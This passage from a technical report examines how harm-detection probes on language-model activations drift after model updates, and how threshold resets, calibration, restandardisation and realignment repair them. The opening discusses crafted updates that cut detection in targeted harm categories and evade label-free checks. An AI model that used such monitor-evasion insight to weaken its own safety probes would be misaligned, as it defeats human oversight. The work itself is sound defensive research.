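Shire and Kim found that the checks that need no new labels missed a deliberately crafted update in some runs. They then tested canaries from three categories of harm, with 99, 71 and 47 prompts. Their check measured how far detection had fallen in each category at the old threshold and raised an alarm if the largest fall exceeded a limit. It flagged all eight of the stronger crafted updates that had cut detection in the targeted category by at least 10 points at both the old threshold and a reset one. It raised no false alarms in 603 trials with harmless updates, but Shire and Kim had chosen the limit to ensure this.

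The canary check was designed after the results of the crafted updates were known, and nobody tried to build an update that would evade it. The test therefore shows that canaries can work when the affected categories are known, but not how well they would work against someone who expected them.

The small number of prompts also makes the size of a drop in detection uncertain. With 47 prompts and a true detection rate of 75%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The drop measured on the canaries was within a factor of 1.5 of the drop on the larger test set in only five of nine cases.

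Canaries test only the kinds of misuse they include, so an operator has to add prompts as new kinds appear. The canaries also have to stay out of the update's training data. Shire and Kim's canaries came from public datasets, whose prompts can end up in training data by accident, as in the HH-harmless runs. If the model is trained on the canaries, the probe may still flag them after it has begun to miss similar prompts that were not in the training data.

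## What resetting the threshold restores

If an update changes a probe's false-positive rate, an operator can usually restore the old rate by resetting the threshold on the new model. This doesn't guarantee the old detection rate, and it can't repair a probe that has become worse at separating harmful prompts from benign ones.

### Setting a new threshold

The reset repeats the procedure that set the original threshold:

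1. Run the 1,000 stored benign prompts through the updated model and score them with the old probe.
2. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. Set the threshold at the tenth-highest score, so that ten prompts, or 1%, reach it.

Resetting the threshold doesn't change the probe's weights, its layer, or its stored means and standard deviations. The operator needs access to the updated model's activations and the prompts themselves, not just their old scores.

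Shire and Kim tested resetting the threshold on their nine first-phase combinations of update and dataset. The false-positive rate returned to 0.98 to 1.02 times its target, or 0.96 to 1.02 times with a fresh sample of benign prompts from the same datasets. The reset also brought the small neural-network probe's false-positive rate within a factor of two of its target in all nine combinations.

This accuracy largely follows from the method. The new threshold comes from the new model's scores, and the test prompts were a random sample from the same pool, so about 1% of them should reach it however the update changed the scores. The figures are also averages over 1,000 redraws, whereas an operator resets the threshold only once. With 1,000 prompts, the true rate after a single reset can easily be anywhere between 0.4% and 1.6%.

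Keeping the threshold the same number of standard deviations above the mean score avoids the sorting, but it can be unreliable. Shire and Kim tried this on a different kind of classifier, which scores prompts by their similarity to stored examples. On Qwen2.5 it cut detection to almost zero at many layers, and on Mistral it left the false-positive rate at 3 to 55 times its target.

### Why detection may not return to its old level

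The Mistral-7B base-to-instruct update shows what a reset can leave unrepaired. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that the probe detected.

| Dataset | Old model | Updated model, old threshold | Updated model, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 39.6% | 79.1% | 35.1% |
| WildGuardMix | 71.3% | 89.4% | 62.6% |

In two combinations, the extra detection at the old threshold came with many more false alarms, and it disappeared when the threshold was reset to a 1% false-positive rate. Detection was then 4.5 and 8.7 percentage points lower than on the old model, because fewer harmful prompts scored above the level that only 1% of benign prompts reach. AUROC barely reflected this loss, falling by only 0.006 and 0.004. In the other seven combinations, detection after the reset was close to its old level or above it.

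An operator with labelled harmful prompts could lower the threshold further to recover the old detection rate, but this would cause more false alarms. In the earlier example where only the harmful scores fell and detection dropped from 75% to 42%, restoring 75% detection requires a threshold of about 1.45, which flags 7.4% of benign prompts.

None of these nine combinations failed open at the probe's chosen layer, so they don't show how much detection a reset restores when scores have fallen. In the Mistral-Instruct release that did fail open, AUROC fell by only 0.004, so a reset would probably recover most of the 37 points of lost detection. It might not recover all of them, because an equally small fall in AUROC came with a loss of almost nine points on WildGuardMix.

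### Which benign prompts to use

The stored prompts have to come from the population on which the operator set the original threshold. *The base case*, the anonymous submission on OLMo-3 and Apertus, also resets thresholds with benign inputs, choosing a new threshold that flags the same share of them as the old threshold did on the old model. According to Shire and Kim, the paper finds that this restores the false-positive rate only if the inputs come from the original population. An update can shift scores more on one kind of text than on another, so a threshold that is right for encyclopedia articles may be wrong for chatbot requests.

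If users' requests have changed since the benign prompts were stored, resetting the threshold on those prompts gives the intended false-positive rate on them but not on live traffic, so the operator needs a newer benign sample. The operator must also protect the stored prompts from tampering, because anyone who can change them can influence the new threshold.

Resetting the threshold so that the probe flags a constant share of live traffic requires no stored prompts, but it fails when the base rate changes.

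### A guarantee against an unlucky sample

Even with the right prompts, resetting the threshold the usual way produces a false-positive rate above the target about half the time. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets and set each threshold so that at most 5% of the benign examples in the data exceeded it. The true false-positive rate was above 5% in about half of the data sets.

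Neyman–Pearson classification aims to miss as few cases as possible while keeping the false-positive rate below a limit α. To do this reliably, Tong and colleagues choose a slightly higher threshold. Sort *n* benign scores from lowest to highest, and flag anything above the *k*-th. The probability that the true false-positive rate exceeds α is then at most

v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n−j), summed from j = k to n,

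where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* items from *n*. The method uses the smallest *k* for which v(k) is at most δ, the risk that the operator will accept.

To keep the risk of exceeding a 1% false-positive rate to at most 5%, the threshold may flag only four of 1,000 stored prompts, instead of ten. The true false-positive rate then averages about 0.5%, and detection in the running example drops from 75% to 66%. With 5,000 stored prompts, the threshold may flag 38 instead of 50, and detection drops only to 72%, so storing more prompts reduces the loss in detection.

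The guarantee holds only if the stored prompts and future benign traffic are drawn independently from the same distribution and scored by the same model. It therefore doesn't cover scores saved from the old model. Shire and Kim point out that it could cover new scores for the same prompts if those prompts represent current benign traffic. Their own reset used the ordinary cutoff and has no such guarantee, and neither method guarantees anything about detection.

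### Keeping several thresholds valid

Many security systems apply several thresholds to one score, for example to log an input, alert a reviewer or block a user. After an update, someone would have to reset each of them. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) proposes recalibrating the whole range of scores at each release instead.

The method sorts the new model's benign scores, estimates the false-positive rate at each one, and interpolates between them. It then converts each raw score to a published score that always corresponds to the same false-positive rate. A threshold of 0.1 on the published scale gives a 10% false-positive rate, 0.3 gives 1%, 0.5 gives 0.1% and 0.7 gives 0.01%. In the running example, a raw score of 2.326 becomes 0.3 on the old model. If an update lowers every score by 1, the new conversion turns 1.326 into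 0.3, so systems that use a threshold of 0.3 don't need to change it.

Berlin tested this on credit-card fraud, using 59,706 legitimate transactions to fit the conversion and 139,315 others to check it. The false-positive rate was within 2.3% (relative) of its target at targets from 10% down to 0.1%. At the 0.01% target the error was 7.2%, but only 13 transactions reached that threshold, so this figure is very uncertain. The test shows that the conversion works on new data from the same source, but it used a single unchanged detector and didn't test the conversion after a real update.

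Strict thresholds need a lot of benign data. To estimate a false-positive rate *p* to within a relative error *r*, with about 95% confidence, Berlin gives the rule

n ≈ 4/(r²p).

Estimating a 1% false positive rate to within a quarter of its value takes 6,400 benign prompts, and estimating a 0.1% rate that precisely takes 64,000. An operator with 1,000 stored prompts therefore can't reliably reset a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of benign prompts.

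Berlin also separates detection from this calibration. A detector that no longer catches fraud could still be converted to the same scale, so a team has to compare detection rates before releasing a new version.

### Recomputing the standardisation

Other repairs keep the threshold and change the activations that the probe receives. The table compares these repairs with resetting the threshold in the nine combinations from Shire and Kim's first phase.

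| Repair | Prompts used | False-positive rate relative to target |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Stored benign | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| New means and standard deviations | Probe's training prompts, half harmful | 1.01 to 1.71 |
| New means and standard deviations | Traffic, 1% harmful | 4.7 to 9.8 on Aegis; 21.9 and 24.4 on WildGuardMix |
| Rotation back to the old activations | Stored benign | Off by more than a factor of 1.5 in 6 of 9 |
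| General linear map back to the old activations | Stored benign | Off by more than a factor of 1.5 in 9 of 9 |

Restandardisation replaces the old model's means and standard deviations with values from the new model and keeps the probe's weights, intercept and threshold. It worked reasonably well on the probe's training prompts, but on ordinary traffic it was worse than no repair in eight of the nine combinations.

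Standardised activations average zero over whatever prompts the operator uses to compute the means, so the average score over those prompts is always the intercept, *b*. In training, half the prompts were harmful, so *b* lies midway between the average benign score and the average harmful score.

In the running example, *b* is 1.5. If the operator restandardises on benign prompts alone, their average score moves from 0 to 1.5, and about 20% of them reach the threshold of 2.326, even if their spread stays the same. This would happen even without an update. A sample with too many harmful prompts lowers every score and causes more misses.

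Restandardisation can also help when scores have fallen. *Frozen input-harm probes under compression*, the anonymous submission, replaces only the means. Shire and Kim report that this recovers most of the detection lost at a fixed threshold on the submission's main layers.

### Mapping new activations back to the old ones

Realignment is meant to undo the update's effect on the activations. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, then applies the old probe to the mapped activations.

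Duan found that realignment repaired all 111 stale probes in a test of 216 cells, without using any labels. The other 105 didn't need repair. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUROC, and realignment restored them to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. As a check, Duan tried random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched pairs of activations, and both made the probes much worse.

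Shire and Kim reached a less favourable conclusion because they measured the false-positive rate at the old threshold. They tested a rotation, which preserves distances between activations, and a more general linear map fitted by ridge regression, which penalises large weights. AUROC stayed within Duan's limits in every case. But the false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with the general map (nine each from the first phase, the second phase and the LoRA fine-tunes), and in 13 of the 27 with the rotation.

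These findings are compatible. Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70, and neither condition depends on the decision threshold. In Shire and Kim's updates, the frozen probes already met the AUROC limits, so realignment had no ranking failure to fix. Realignment can therefore restore a damaged ranking and still leave the wrong share of benign prompts above the decision threshold.

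Ridge regression may contribute to the threshold error by pulling its predictions towards the average, which would lower the highest scores. Shire and Kim's tests of this explanation gave mixed results. Either way, an operator who realigns a probe should also reset the threshold on the mapped scores, preferably with benign prompts that weren't used to fit the map.

Realignment doesn't always restore ranking either. According to Shire and Kim, *Fighting the drift*, the anonymous submission on later training stages, finds that realignment closes much of the gap between an old probe and a newly fitted one. But the realigned probe can still be worse than the new one, and is sometimes worse than the unrepaired old probe.

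### When only a new probe will do

Resetting the threshold helps little when a probe's signal has weakened, as in Varshney's constructed tests. An operator can check a real probe for this problem by resetting the threshold and then measuring detection on labelled harmful prompts. If detection is still too low, Duan recommends trying realignment, and retraining with labels only if realignment fails.

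For most of the public updates that Shire and Kim measured, a new probe would have improved the ranking very little. When they compared new probes fitted to the updated models with probes fitted to the old ones, the median change in AUROC over 16 comparisons was +0.002, so the updates hadn't made harmful and benign prompts harder to separate. The frozen probes' AUROC had barely changed either. Duan's fine-tunes damaged the ranking much more, and retraining recovered nearly all of the loss.

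In some cases the operator needs a new probe and can skip these tests, for instance when the new model's activations have a different length, or when the old probe learned the format of its training data instead of the harm. The new probe will have its own scale of scores, so the operator also has to set a new threshold on the updated model.
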